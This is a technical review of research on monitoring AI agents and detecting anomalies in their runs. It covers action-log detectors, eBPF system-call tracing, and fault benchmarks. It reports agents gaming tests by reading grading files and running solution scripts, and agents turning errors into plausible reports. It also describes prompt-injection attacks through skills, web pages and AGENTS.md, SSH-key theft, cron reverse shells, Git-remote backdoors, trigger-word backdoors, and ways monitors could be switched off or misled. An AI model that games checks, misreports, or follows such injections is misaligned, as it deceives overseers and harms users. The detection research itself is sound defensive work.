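Trajectory Guard learned from 5,752 good runs, but Advani chose its threshold using artificial anomalies. OpenAI's GPT-5 made both these and the test anomalies by adding one to three unsuitable steps to a good run. An operator would therefore have to produce some anomalies, though not real attacks, and the threshold might suit real failures less well than artificial ones.

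Many of the artificial anomalies are safe. In one published example, an agent handling roaming charges and a phone upgrade also checks for scheduled maintenance on phone masts, which a helpful agent might do for a customer with poor reception.

Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on failures from two outside sources. It caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failures from Who&When, a collection of logs from multi-agent systems. Neither test set included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar could have done just as well. These results therefore do not show whether Trajectory Guard can distinguish a new attack from a new but legitimate task.

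### Agent-Sentry: where each argument came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) also learns from past runs, but it records the source of every argument. The source may be the user's request, a trusted tool such as the user's contact list, or something untrusted such as an incoming email. However an attacker words a hidden instruction, the values it supplies still reach the agent through an untrusted source.

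Agent-Sentry checks each proposed action in up to three layers. A classifier uses the order of calls and the sources of the arguments to allow the action, block it or leave it undecided. For undecided actions, the second layer checks sensitive values, such as addresses and account numbers, against a list from past normal runs. It allows the action only if the values are on the list and come from trusted sources. In the third layer, a language-model judge decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

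In one test, a user wants to delete a calendar event, but a hidden instruction leads the agent to email a woman called Lily. Other users have good reasons to email her, so a list of permitted addresses would either let the attack through or block genuine messages. Agent-Sentry leaves the action undecided at first because the address came from an untrusted source. The judge then blocks it because the user never mentioned an email.

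Unlike the other two detectors, Agent-Sentry needs attack examples. Its dataset has 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful injections from seven agents. One version of the classifier uses the machine-learning method XGBoost and trains on labelled benign and malicious calls. The other combines 11 hand-written checks, but Sequeira and colleagues chose the combinations by comparing benign and malicious calls.

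On held-out runs from this dataset, the XGBoost version allowed 96.4% of benign runs and blocked 96.8% of injections. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge, which keeps the added delay small. One weakness is that Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to report where each value came from. It compares these reports with the text of earlier tool results, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this only reduces how much it depends on a model that an attacker may have influenced.

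### When the agent's language model changes

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tests whether backdoor detectors trained on one language model's runs work on another's. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Some of Sanna's agents had malicious examples in their instructions, which led them to collect and reveal files when a request contained a word such as "confidential". Others used tools that secretly copied data to an outside address.

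The dataset has 1,198 runs, half of them with backdoors, from six models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. For each model, Sanna trained a classifier on 160 labelled runs, using 51 measures of timing, order, tool use and data size. The classifiers were right 92.7% of the time on the model they were trained on, but only 49.2% of the time on the others, which is about chance.

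Timing differed most between models. Five of the ten timing measures varied strongly, compared with none of the 15 sequence measures. Sanna notes that some of this difference may come from the providers' hardware and networks. Because the sequence measures were more stable, rules about order, like those of TraceAegis, may transfer to a new model better than a timing profile. Liu and colleagues did not test this, since they varied only the model that checks the runs, not the one that drives the agent. The sequence measures also could not separate backdoored runs from normal ones on their own.

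Sanna's classifiers learned from labelled backdoors, so their results are not a direct test of training on normal runs alone. Dubey's monitor, which learned only from normal runs, also failed after a change of model.

Training on all six models together raised accuracy to 89.8%, and telling the classifier which model had produced each run raised it to 90.6%. Nearly all the benefit came from having training runs from every model, although Sanna presents the model's identity as the solution. Adding the identity gained only two more correct classifications in about 240 test runs.

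Even these results probably overstate how well the method works, because Sanna checked that every backdoored run differed noticeably from the normal average on at least two measures. The false-alarm rate was still about 7%. Sanna estimates that a company with 10,000 runs a day, 100 of them backdoored, would get about 703 false alarms and 93 correct ones.

### New routes that are legitimate

TraceAegis accepts new combinations of familiar units, such as a first visit to both cardiology and dermatology, but it flags every unit it has not seen before, even if that unit is sensible. Its false-alarm rates of 3% to 8% with the stronger models were measured on the same two agents whose runs supplied the rules. Abbasi and colleagues list no test of TraceAegis under changed conditions in their audit of detector tests, so its false-alarm rate on new routes could be much higher.

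The nearest evidence for Trajectory Guard is that its F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten. Advani found that precision also dropped on the longer runs. The network has to compress every run into 128 numbers, so it rebuilds long valid runs less accurately and they look more anomalous. An agent that takes a careful, roundabout route could trigger a false alarm just because its run is long.

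Agent-Sentry provides the clearest evidence. Sequeira and colleagues tested it on 126 benign runs and 544 successful injections from the existing benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The table shows the results for the rule-based version.

| Runs used to fit Agent-Sentry | Benign runs blocked | Injections blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The test runs themselves | 4.9% | 94.3% |
| Other runs from the same two benchmarks | 12.9% | 93.2% |
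| Sequeira and colleagues' own dataset | 20.9% | 95.0% |

Agent-Sentry blocked more benign runs as the runs became less familiar, while the share of attacks it blocked hardly changed. The paper's summary gives the figures from the top row, which are the least relevant to an agent doing something new. The XGBoost version did worse, blocking 35.6% of benign runs after training on the authors' own dataset.

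New sequences of calls explain only part of this. Many requests in the two benchmarks, such as an instruction to pay the bill in a file, leave all the payment details to an untrusted source, so a legitimate account number looks much like an injected one. Sequeira and colleagues do not separate the two causes.

Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors separately on new tasks and new tools. New tasks with familiar tools made no clear difference to how well the detectors ranked runs. Replacing all the familiar tool names with an "unknown" marker raised the false-alarm rate of a detector that reads the sequence of calls from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some tool names during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%, but the detector still became worse at separating hijacked runs from normal ones.

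Agent-Sentry blocked many more benign runs when the dataset changed, even though the tools stayed the same. The new requests were written in a different style, whereas the tasks in Abbasi and colleagues' test all came from one synthetic benchmark. A detector may therefore reject a new task even when it knows the tools involved.

Sequeira and colleagues suggest updating Agent-Sentry regularly with newly observed runs. Somebody would have to check those runs for attacks first. Until a new route has passed review, an operator could hold unfamiliar actions for approval instead of blocking them. This would suit large payments better than live chats, where a customer is waiting for an answer.

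## AgentSight and AgentSpy: comparing the agent's log with what the machine did

TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and Agent-Sentry all judge an agent by its tool calls, but one call can start a long chain of activity that the action log leaves out. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a bibliography for invented references using a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of task. An attacker has added an instruction to the skill to run `sync_cache.sh` before reporting. The log shows a single command that finished without an error, but the script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, to `drop.example.net`. It then runs the check the user expected, so the result looks normal too.

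That log is accurate but incomplete, because the agent's software records each command and the text it returns, and not what a program does after it starts. Harmless runs have the same gap. In one, a single logged piece of code connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles.

### Recording system calls with eBPF

System calls, including those that start other programs, go to the kernel, the core of an operating system. A monitor in the kernel can record these calls whichever program makes them. But changing the kernel is risky, because a mistake can crash the whole machine. eBPF, which Linux introduced in 2014, avoids this risk. *ProfInfer* (2026) explains that eBPF runs small sandboxed programs inside the kernel without modifying or recompiling it.

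*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how eBPF monitoring works. An administrator attaches an eBPF program to a hook, which is a point in the kernel such as the creation of a new process. Before loading the program, the kernel checks that it will finish and use only permitted memory, and rejects it otherwise. Once loaded, the program runs every time the event occurs. It can keep information between events in tables called maps, and it sends its records through a buffer to ordinary software for analysis. The agent needs no changes and does not have to cooperate.

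These records are reliable only if the agent cannot interfere with the kernel. Cui and colleagues assume that it cannot, but an agent with administrator rights could presumably switch the monitor off. The kernel also records only what happens on the machine itself, so its records would not show the customer's address in a reply sent through an outside mail service.

### How AgentSight connects the model's messages to system calls

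System calls show what an agent did but not why. A coding agent that writes a data analysis script makes much the same calls as one that writes malware. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore records both the system calls and the agent's conversation with its language model.

That conversation is encrypted on the network, but eBPF can also attach to functions in ordinary programs. AgentSight attaches to the encryption and decryption functions in libraries such as OpenSSL, so it captures the text before encryption or after decryption. In effect, it makes its own action log from the model's requests, without relying on the agent's software. A second eBPF program records new processes, opened files and network connections, but only those that come from the agent or its descendant processes.

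AgentSight then uses three signals to work out which model response led to which system calls. The first is process lineage, which links a program to the agent that directly or indirectly started it. The second is timing, since an action within a 100 to 500 millisecond window after a response probably belongs to it. The third is matching text, such as a filename or web address that appears in both the response and a system call. If a response includes the command `make test` and a child process of the agent starts `make` with the argument `test` 200 milliseconds later, all three signals link that process to the response.

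A second language model reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's task. Zheng and colleagues demonstrate this in three cases:

- **Prompt injection:** a coding agent had to download and build a program, but a web page linked from the program's instructions contained a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified an attack because the actions did not fit the stated goal.
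- **A loop:** a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. The second model traced the problem to the repeated tool error.
- **A team of six coding agents:** the agents lost time waiting for one another to release files, which showed up in a trace of 3,153 events.

The injection case is the best reason to join the two records, because the theft looked like a build step in the agent's log. An ordinary action log would have shown the loop. All three cases are demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the second model raises an alarm on normal runs. That model also reads text that an attacker may have written, and Bühler and colleagues warn that such text can mislead a judge.

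AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average and 4.9% at most. According to the released tool's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, users can run Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI or any other command under AgentSight.

### When an action happens hours later

The three signals work when an action follows quickly and comes from the agent's own processes. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, describe an attack that meets neither condition. A compromised agent writes a script, schedules it with cron (a standard program that starts jobs at set times), and exits. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a connection that lets the attacker type commands.

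AgentSight would miss the connection because its filter drops events from cron, which is not descended from the agent. Recording every process on the machine would not help, because the hour's delay is far outside the time window. A matching filename would be the only remaining clue, and different files can have the same name.

AgentLoupe replaces this matching with labels that stay on the files. When it captures a new prompt to the language model, it gives the prompt a number and labels the thread that sent it. The label then passes on in the following ways:

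1. A process that the agent starts inherits the label.
2. When a labelled process writes a file, the label is attached to the kernel's record of that file.
3. A process that later opens or runs the file picks up the label.
4. Network connections carry the label from the sending process to the receiving one.

In the cron attack, the script and the cron schedule both carry the label of the original prompt. Cron and the shell that runs the script get this label when they open the files, so the later connection has it too, however long the delay.

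Bao and colleagues tested this attack with Claude Code, and AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the prompt. In their second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session read the file and ran the command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the label on the file.

Labels can spread too far. Under these rules, a nightly backup program that reads one file the agent wrote would pick up the agent's label and could pass it to every file it writes afterwards. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label, linked to the old one, at each independent prompt. Users can also exclude certain items or make labels expire. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread wrongly or get lost.

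The table shows how much longer three tasks took with each tool, averaged over five runs by Bao and colleagues.

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, labels not passed on | AgentLoupe, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

AgentLoupe's average is 6.7%, compared with 2.9% for AgentSight. Passing labels on costs most during compilation, probably because compilers open and write many files.

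Agent-Warden also passes labels through files, but it does not read the model's messages. Its label shows only that a process or file is connected to the agent and does not identify the prompt. When a child process ends, Agent-Warden also marks its parent, even if no data passed between them. Cui and colleagues chose this so that short-lived helper programs would not break the chain of labels, but it makes the spreading problem worse. The overhead was 0.2% to 3.5% on their test workloads.

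### AgentSpy's graph of commands, files and hosts

AgentSight and AgentLoupe explain individual runs, while AgentSpy can also compare repeated runs of the same task, which is closer to learning what is normal. AgentSpy runs the agent in a small virtual machine that starts from the same state each time, and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts.

AgentSpy summarises each run as a star-shaped graph. The run is at the centre, connected to every command it executed, every file it read or wrote and every host it contacted. Each connection has a count. To compare two runs, AgentSpy turns the counts for one type of resource into proportions. Each resource then has two proportions, one per run. Adding up the smaller of the two for every resource gives the overlap $m$, and the similarity works out as

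$$\text{similarity} = \frac{m}{2-m}$$

Runs with no resource in common have a similarity of 0. If one run contacts Crossref 10 times and a second database twice, and another run contacts them 20 and 4 times, the similarity is 1 because the proportions match. A third run that contacts the two databases equally often has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the first two runs. AgentSpy averages the similarities for commands, files and hosts.

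Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash). They compared sets of three runs of the same task with sets that included runs of a very different task. Runs in the same-task set were more similar to each other in 92.2% of comparisons, which can be read like an AUROC of about 0.92. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average similarity was 0.60 for same-task sets and 0.30 for mixed ones.

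Telling apart two tasks that need different skills is much easier than noticing a small theft within one task. In one harmless run of the bibliography task, the agent made 175 connections to three hosts. If it had also made a single connection to `drop.example.net`, the host similarity between the runs with and without that connection would be 175/177, or 0.99. Harmless repeats of this task had host similarities of 0.67 to 0.79, so the theft would change the hosts less than normal variation between runs does.

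An alarm for any host not seen before would catch the theft, but it would also flag the third harmless run, in which the agent contacted three hosts it had not used in the other two harmless runs. Learning which hosts are normal for a task takes more than three runs.

### What correct results can hide

Bühler and colleagues also used the graphs to look for unwanted behaviour in runs that had passed all their tests. They counted each combination of task and model as one case, and kept the 88 cases in which all three runs passed. Two of the researchers read the reports independently and disagreed on only two cases.

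| Behaviour in at least one of the three runs | Cases out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Any activity unrelated to the task | 16 (18%) |
| Contacting a service irrelevant to the task | 8 |
| Reading the files used to grade the task | 6 (7%) |
| Exploring the surrounding system | 5 |

The second, third and fourth rows are overlapping subsets of the first. The 18% is a share of cases, not runs, so the share of individual runs with unrelated activity could be much lower.

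All six cases of reading the grading files involved DeepSeek V4 Flash. In two cases, also with DeepSeek, the agent ran the benchmark's solution script instead of working out the answer. These are clear examples of an agent reaching a correct result through an unauthorised shortcut. The other unrelated activities vary in seriousness, and one was only a web search the task had not asked for. The reviewers also found 15 cases (17%) in which the agent reached its result without the skill's guidance, which may be a sensible choice.

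People found these cases by reading reports, so the figures do not measure how well software could detect them. Bühler and colleagues also did not test how many cases the reviewers would have found from the action log alone. When an agent opens a grading file with a simple command, the log contains that command, so the machine's record matters more when a script opens the file.

### AgentSpy's security rules and the backdoor they missed

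For security, AgentSpy checks system calls against fixed rules and raises an alert if a single call breaks one. The rules forbid reading passwords and private keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places, gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts not on the task's list. The SSH theft would raise two alerts, one when the program opens the key and another when it connects to the unknown host.

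Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five attacks from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of malicious skills. They ran each attack five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy caught 14 of these, including every completed case of data theft, data destruction, denial of service and malware.

The four misses were all backdoors. A script added a malicious remote to the settings of Git, a version control program. A remote is the address of a server that Git can send code to. The change stayed inside the agent's workspace, where writing is allowed, and the agent never sent anything to the new address, so no rule applied. But the user's code could go to the attacker the next time somebody used that remote. Bühler and colleagues suggest a rule that flags new remotes in tasks that do not need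 them. Adding a remote is often normal, so someone would have to decide which tasks those are.

None of the 32 runs without a completed attack raised an alert. Even if the runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% at 95% confidence. The result also depends on the tasks chosen. In this test, AgentSpy allowed connections only to the model provider's hosts. GPT-5.6 Terra had contacted other hosts in 31 of the 77 tasks in the earlier experiment, and each of those tasks would have raised at least one alert under the same restriction. Avoiding false alarms therefore depends largely on writing a suitable list of allowed hosts for each task.

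Bühler and colleagues found no statistically significant slowdown from the monitoring tools, but the agent's own running time varied so much that the test could detect only large effects. In one security task, the median time was 141 seconds with monitoring and 107 without.

### Checking agreement and learning a joint pattern

An operator who has both the agent's log and the system telemetry can check that they agree and treat a mismatch as a warning. The operator can also learn how the two normally vary together and flag unusual combinations, even when the records agree.

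*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) proposes a strict agreement check that matches every change the agent made against every successful action in the audit log, by action type and target. A change without a log entry suggests that the agent bypassed its controls, while an entry without a change suggests a forged log. If the agent had permission to change one file but changed another, both files appear as mismatches. The check cannot detect theft of data that the agent only reads, because reading changes nothing.

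*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares what an agent reports with the requests its tools received. A wrapper around each tool logs the requests in a folder that the agent cannot write to. In the paper's example, an agent reports searching in the Montreal region, but its request was for Ashburn. The comparison exposes this kind of error without training on past runs.

Agreement is harder to define for scripts. In the SSH theft, the log contains a command to run `sync_cache.sh`, and the machine ran it, so comparing commands finds no mismatch. Comparing files would flag the stolen keys, but also almost every harmless script, because scripts routinely open files that don't appear in the log. The operator needs to know what each command normally does. AgentSpy's handwritten rules supply part of that knowledge, and a detector could learn more of it from ordinary runs.

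Such a detector might learn that a bibliography check reads the bibliography and contacts a few publication databases. It could then treat reading the private key as a contextual anomaly, even though another task might read the same key for a good reason. It might also catch the Git backdoor if ordinary runs of the task never changed Git's settings. It would still have trouble detecting the misdirected kettle reply, because the destination in the log matches the one the machine recorded and the message is a normal size.

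| System | Checks agreement | Learns the joint pattern of ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | A language model judges whether the actions fit the task | No |
| AgentLoupe | A language model judges the labelled events | No |
| Agent-Warden | No, it uses only the machine's record | No |
| AgentSpy | Only when a person reads both records | No, it compares repeated runs using the machine's record alone |

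Learning from the machine's record alone is an established method. STIDE, one of the detectors tested in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), learns which sequences of six system calls occur in ordinary runs of a particular workload and flags new ones. LLM-MAD learns from both logs and measurements, but for cloud services. For agents, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses both kernel and application features as detector inputs.

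### AgBench as possible training data

Learning a joint pattern requires many runs with both records on the same clock. Han, Saikumar and colleagues (2026) released such data in *AgBench*, although they collected it to compare agents running on personal computers with agents in the cloud. They used 60 tasks, from adding up sales in a spreadsheet to repairing software. They ran each task under 32 combinations of computer, deployment and number of simultaneous tasks, producing 1,920 runs and about 115 GB of data.

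The action log in AgBench contains the model's messages, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the time of each event. The resource records contain processor time, memory use, and disk reads and writes. Each task runs in its own container, an isolated environment whose resource use is measured separately, so a researcher can match a rise in memory use to the tool call that was running. The data also include whether each run passed its test, so a researcher could fit a detector to successful runs only.

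AgBench's resource records do not include network traffic, system calls or the names of opened files. A detector trained on them could learn that video conversion uses a lot of processor time, but it could not detect a script contacting a new host. It could also miss the earlier example of an agent that sent too much data for its number of calls, because AgBench records what agents send to cloud models but not their other network traffic. AgBench reports GPU use only for the whole computer, so when several tasks share the GPU, the records don't show how much each one used.

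The data also have no labels for anomalies or unsafe behaviour. Failed tests are a poor substitute, because many failures came from overloaded hardware. On one computer, agents using only a local model completed 35 of the 60 tasks when they ran one at a time, but only 12 when eight ran at once. Passing a test doesn't prove safe behaviour either, since some agents read the grading files.

Each task has 32 runs, but no two have the same settings in the main experiment. A detector fitted to all of them might learn the differences between computers and workloads more readily than the normal variation in an agent's behaviour. *AgentCgroup* used steadier conditions, with one computer and one coding agent. It recorded the times of tool calls and took measurements every second, but only of processor and memory use. AgentSpy's experiments recorded the files and hosts missing from both of these datasets,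 but included only three runs for each task and model.

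## AgentChaosBench and silent failures: faults that leave little trace

AgBench records whether each run passed its test but not what went wrong, so it cannot show which faults a detector misses. AgentChaosBench, introduced in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), can show this. To build it, Zhang, Li and colleagues injected ten kinds of fault into working applications and recorded a clean run of each task for comparison. Some of the faults leave an explicit error, but others leave a trace in which every step seems to have succeeded. Many failures that occur without injection leave the same kind of trace.

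### Ten faults in five applications

The five applications produce database queries, books, social media posts, advertising web pages and recruitment material. Each has three to five agents, built with three different frameworks. All agents run on the same local model, Qwen3.5-9B, with randomness turned off, so any difference between a faulty run and the matching clean run should come from the fault.

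Zhang and colleagues intercepted each agent's calls to tools, the language model, other agents and guardrails (checks that block requests that break a policy). Their interceptors can delay or replace a response, raise an error or send a request to the wrong place. The researchers ran five tasks per application, each under every fault and once without any. This produced 275 traces, 250 faulty and 25 clean, with each clean trace matched to ten faulty ones. They then removed every marker showing that a fault had been injected and checked automatically that each fault had left its intended sign.

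The traces contain each span's type, status, duration, input and output, but no measurements of processor, memory or network use. The benchmark therefore tests what an action log with timings can reveal.

### How much evidence each fault leaves

Zhang and colleagues group the faults by mechanism, but they found that how hard a fault was to identify depended more on whether the evidence reveals it on its own or only when compared with something else. The table lists the faults in that order. The last two columns show the number of cases, out of 25, in which a language model included the right fault in its first three guesses.

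| Evidence | Fault | What the trace contains | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Tool failure | Error status on the tool's span | 25 | 24 |
| Explicit error | Agent timeout | Timeout error on a request to another agent | 20 | 23 |
| Unusual number | Slow tool | About 15 extra seconds on a short call | 9 | 11 |
| Unusual number | Loop | At least three calls with the same tool and input | 6 | 2 |
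| Unusual number | Slow agent | About 15 extra seconds on a call of variable length | 13 | 7 |
| Difference from a normal run | Context overflow | Output over 1.3 times its size in the clean run | 1 | 0 |
| Difference from a normal run | Wrong agent | A request to an agent that should not get it | 3 | 10 |
| Difference from a normal run | Wrong tool | Unsuitable data from a different tool | 5 | 3 |
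| Difference from a normal run | Corrupted output | A plausible but altered tool result | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the policy | Guardrail bypass | A normal "pass" | 1 | 1 |

There are eleven possible answers, including "no fault", so three random guesses would include the right one in about seven of 25 cases. Most of the figures below the explicit errors are therefore no better than chance.

Even a 15-second delay can be hidden by normal variation, because a request to another agent takes as long as that agent needs to do its work. With the delay added, the measured time ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer than in the clean run.

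### Results for language models

On the first guess, the four local Qwen models identified the right fault in 13.6% to 19.2% of faulty traces, and DeepSeek-v4-pro did so in 24.8%. Random guessing would get 9%. DeepSeek identified the faulty component in 31% of cases, and both the fault and the component in 22%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek test, nearly half of its first guesses changed, but its overall accuracy hardly changed.

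All of these baselines are general language models that received a trace and a list of possible faults but no examples. None is a trained anomaly detector, and five clean runs per application are too few to train one. Their low scores therefore do not show that the traces lack evidence of the faults. DeepSeek named only 2 of the 25 loops within three guesses, even though its version of the trace included a count of identical calls. A rule that flags three identical calls would catch all 25, because Zhang and colleagues checked that every loop contained them. It might also flag harmless repetition, such as the 1,591 identical status checks that the agents' framework made in one trace. Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detectors to future work. A detector that learned how long each tool usually takes should also catch most of the slow tools.

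Identifying which fault occurred is harder than detecting that one occurred. Qwen3-14B correctly labelled 24 of the 25 clean runs and DeepSeek 22, which gives false-alarm rates of 4% and 12%. But the published results do not show how often a model detected a fault but misidentified it.

The traces are also too long for most of the local models, with a median of about 108,000 tokens and a maximum of about 638,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore condensed each span into one line with its duration, output size, repeat count and a short preview. DeepSeek was slightly more accurate with the condensed traces than with the full ones, and the whole test cost $1.91 instead of $16.45.

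### What a clean run adds

Zhang and colleagues also gave three of the Qwen models the matched clean trace. The share of cases in which a model's three guesses included the right fault rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. For Qwen3-14B, it rose by 55 points on context overflow and 35 on slow tools, because the model could compare sizes and durations. On corrupted output, the share fell by 5 to 15 points. A plausible wrong answer differs from the right one, but the text doesn't show which differences the fault caused.

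Comparison with the clean run did not help detect guardrail bypass. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a request is harmless, the guardrail in the clean run also records a pass, so the two traces look the same. This is hard to reconcile with their check, which required every bypass trace to contain a request that the guardrail should have blocked. A working guardrail would have blocked that request in the clean run, and comparing the traces would have exposed the fault. If the requests were harmless, the bypass changed nothing that a detector could find. In a single trace, a forged pass looks the same as a real one, and a detector must know the policy to recognise it. An operator could repeat the policy check on a separate system and compare the two verdicts.

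Operators also don't normally have a matched clean run, because a real customer's request usually runs only once. A detector trained on ordinary runs has to compare that request with other requests, which vary more in size and duration.

Injected faults can also be easier to find than real ones. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults by editing finished traces. A rule based only on a side effect of the editing found every fault in one of their datasets, so they stopped treating those results as evidence. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by injecting faults while the application runs. They checked that each fault left a sign, but not that the sign was as faint as in a real failure.

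In each of the 216 faulty traces in *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026), a component passes on a reference to the wrong record, a later step updates that record successfully, and a final check finds the mismatch. Five language models detected these failures almost perfectly, even when given only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions. With only those fields, though, they identified the step where the fault began in at most 0.5% of cases, compared with 34% to 97% with the full traces. Detection was easy because the trace ended with a failed check, without which the update would have looked like a success.

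### Failures without an error message

A silent failure is a run that misses its goal without an error or a crash. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks, run on two security-focused datasets. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies a personal assistant in daily use. The assistant had 4,286 unit tests, but its language model still sometimes turned an error into a fluent, plausible report for the user.

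Tools can also fail silently by returning a normal-looking response that does not answer the request. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured such failures in 15 real services. Even when warned, the agent gave a wrong answer 70% of the time. A short prompt that allowed it to answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate to 18%.

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues made an early attempt to train detectors for such failures. They collected OpenTelemetry traces from a stock market assistant and a research-writing assistant, varying the language model, the user's request and the quality of the agents' instructions. From each trace they computed 16 features covering tokens, delays, the path through agents and tools, the prompts, and the model used.

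The table compares three of their detectors. XGBoost was trained on labelled normal and anomalous runs. SVDD, which draws a boundary around normal examples, was trained only on normal runs, and K-means was trained without labels. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Detector | Stock market: recall, false alarms | Research writing: recall, false alarms |
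|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 97%, 0.4% | 99%, 12% |
| SVDD | 96%, 3% | 98%, 24% |
| K-means | 95%, 31% | 81%, 14% |

Pathak and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which was 98% and 95% for XGBoost and 96% and 90% for SVDD. Accuracy doesn't show how often SVDD raised false alarms, and it wrongly flagged 12 of 49 normal runs on the writing assistant. SVDD also needed labelled anomalies indirectly, because the researchers tuned its settings on validation data that contained them. The stock market dataset probably has 4,725 runs rather than the stated 4,275, since the class counts and test results fit the larger number.

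The labels make the task easier than the paper's title suggests. Pathak and colleagues list missing details in the final answer as a silent failure, but they labelled a run anomalous only for drift, errors or cycles. Drift means leaving the path an expert expected. An error means that a span has an error status, so it is not silent. A cycle means using any agent or tool more than once, so an assistant that looked up two share prices in separate calls would count as anomalous.

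A detector can identify cycles almost directly from the features, which include the total number of steps and the number of different steps. These path features were the most influential for both XGBoost and SVDD. On the stock market data, XGBoost missed 13 anomalies, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs typically took a short, slightly wrong path without repetition or errors, which makes them the best examples of silent failure in the test.

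Training only on normal runs works less well when the labels mark whether each step was correct. Ma and colleagues tested 25 detectors on 17,180 labelled steps from MAADBench's puzzles. The best detector trained only on normal steps had an AUROC of 0.70, and the best one trained on labelled failures had 0.88. Choosing the wrong puzzle to solve next was the hardest mistake to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. Ma and colleagues also note that Pathak and colleagues' datasets are not public, so others cannot check the earlier results.

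### Omissions and the shape of a run

When an agent leaves out a necessary action, its trace may contain neither an error nor a cycle. Ramesh Arvind Naagarajan and Stefan Streif, in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call this an omission if the agent stops while the goal is still reachable. In one of their examples, an airline's support agent looks up a customer who needs a reservation changed, then transfers the customer to a human without changing the reservation. The trace contains no error, and each step could belong to a successful run.

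Naagarajan and Streif took their test data from τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service and scores each run by the final state of the database. To separate omissions from harmful actions, they replayed each failed run and checked after every step whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. A step that made this impossible was called decisive. Only 66 of the 596 failures had a decisive step, and the other 530 were omissions.

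Detectors that look for unusual structure find little to flag in such runs. One detector, which counted repeated tool calls and repeated moves between tools, found repetition in only 27% of failed runs, compared with 14% of successful ones. Another learned the transitions between tools in successful runs and flagged unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of 0.62.

### A reference built from successful runs

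Naagarajan and Streif instead measure the model's activations, the numbers inside its neural network, just before each action. From successful runs alone, they calculate the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number. A step's score is its typical distance from those averages:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at step $t$ and $d$ is its length, which is 4,096 for the Llama model in the main test. The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance but doesn't account for how the activations vary together. A run's score is the highest score among its steps.

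Neither the action log nor system telemetry contains activations. An operator can record them for a model running on its own servers, but usually not for one it accesses through a commercial provider.

The table gives AUROC on 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded. Transcript length and step count are simple baselines that ignore what the agent did.

| Detector | Airline | Retail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
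| Transcript length | 0.740 | 0.456 | 0.640 |
| Step count | 0.769 | 0.585 | 0.716 |
| Repeated calls and similar text | – | – | 0.670 |
| Unfamiliar tool transitions | – | – | 0.619 |
| Text compared with successful runs | 0.694 | 0.612 | 0.551 |
| Language-model judge | 0.417 | 0.521 | 0.433 |
| Activations | 0.783 | 0.794 | 0.787 |

Activations gave the best result, but on airline tasks they were barely better than counting steps, because failing agents there worked longer before giving up. Their clear advantage is on retail tasks, where length predicts failure poorly, but the retail data include only 18 successful runs. The paper's main significance tests compare activations with transcript length, a weaker baseline than step count. Adjusting for transcript length reduced the activations' overall AUROC to 0.679. On a separate set of 73 failures without tool errors, their AUROC was 0.624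 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.72).

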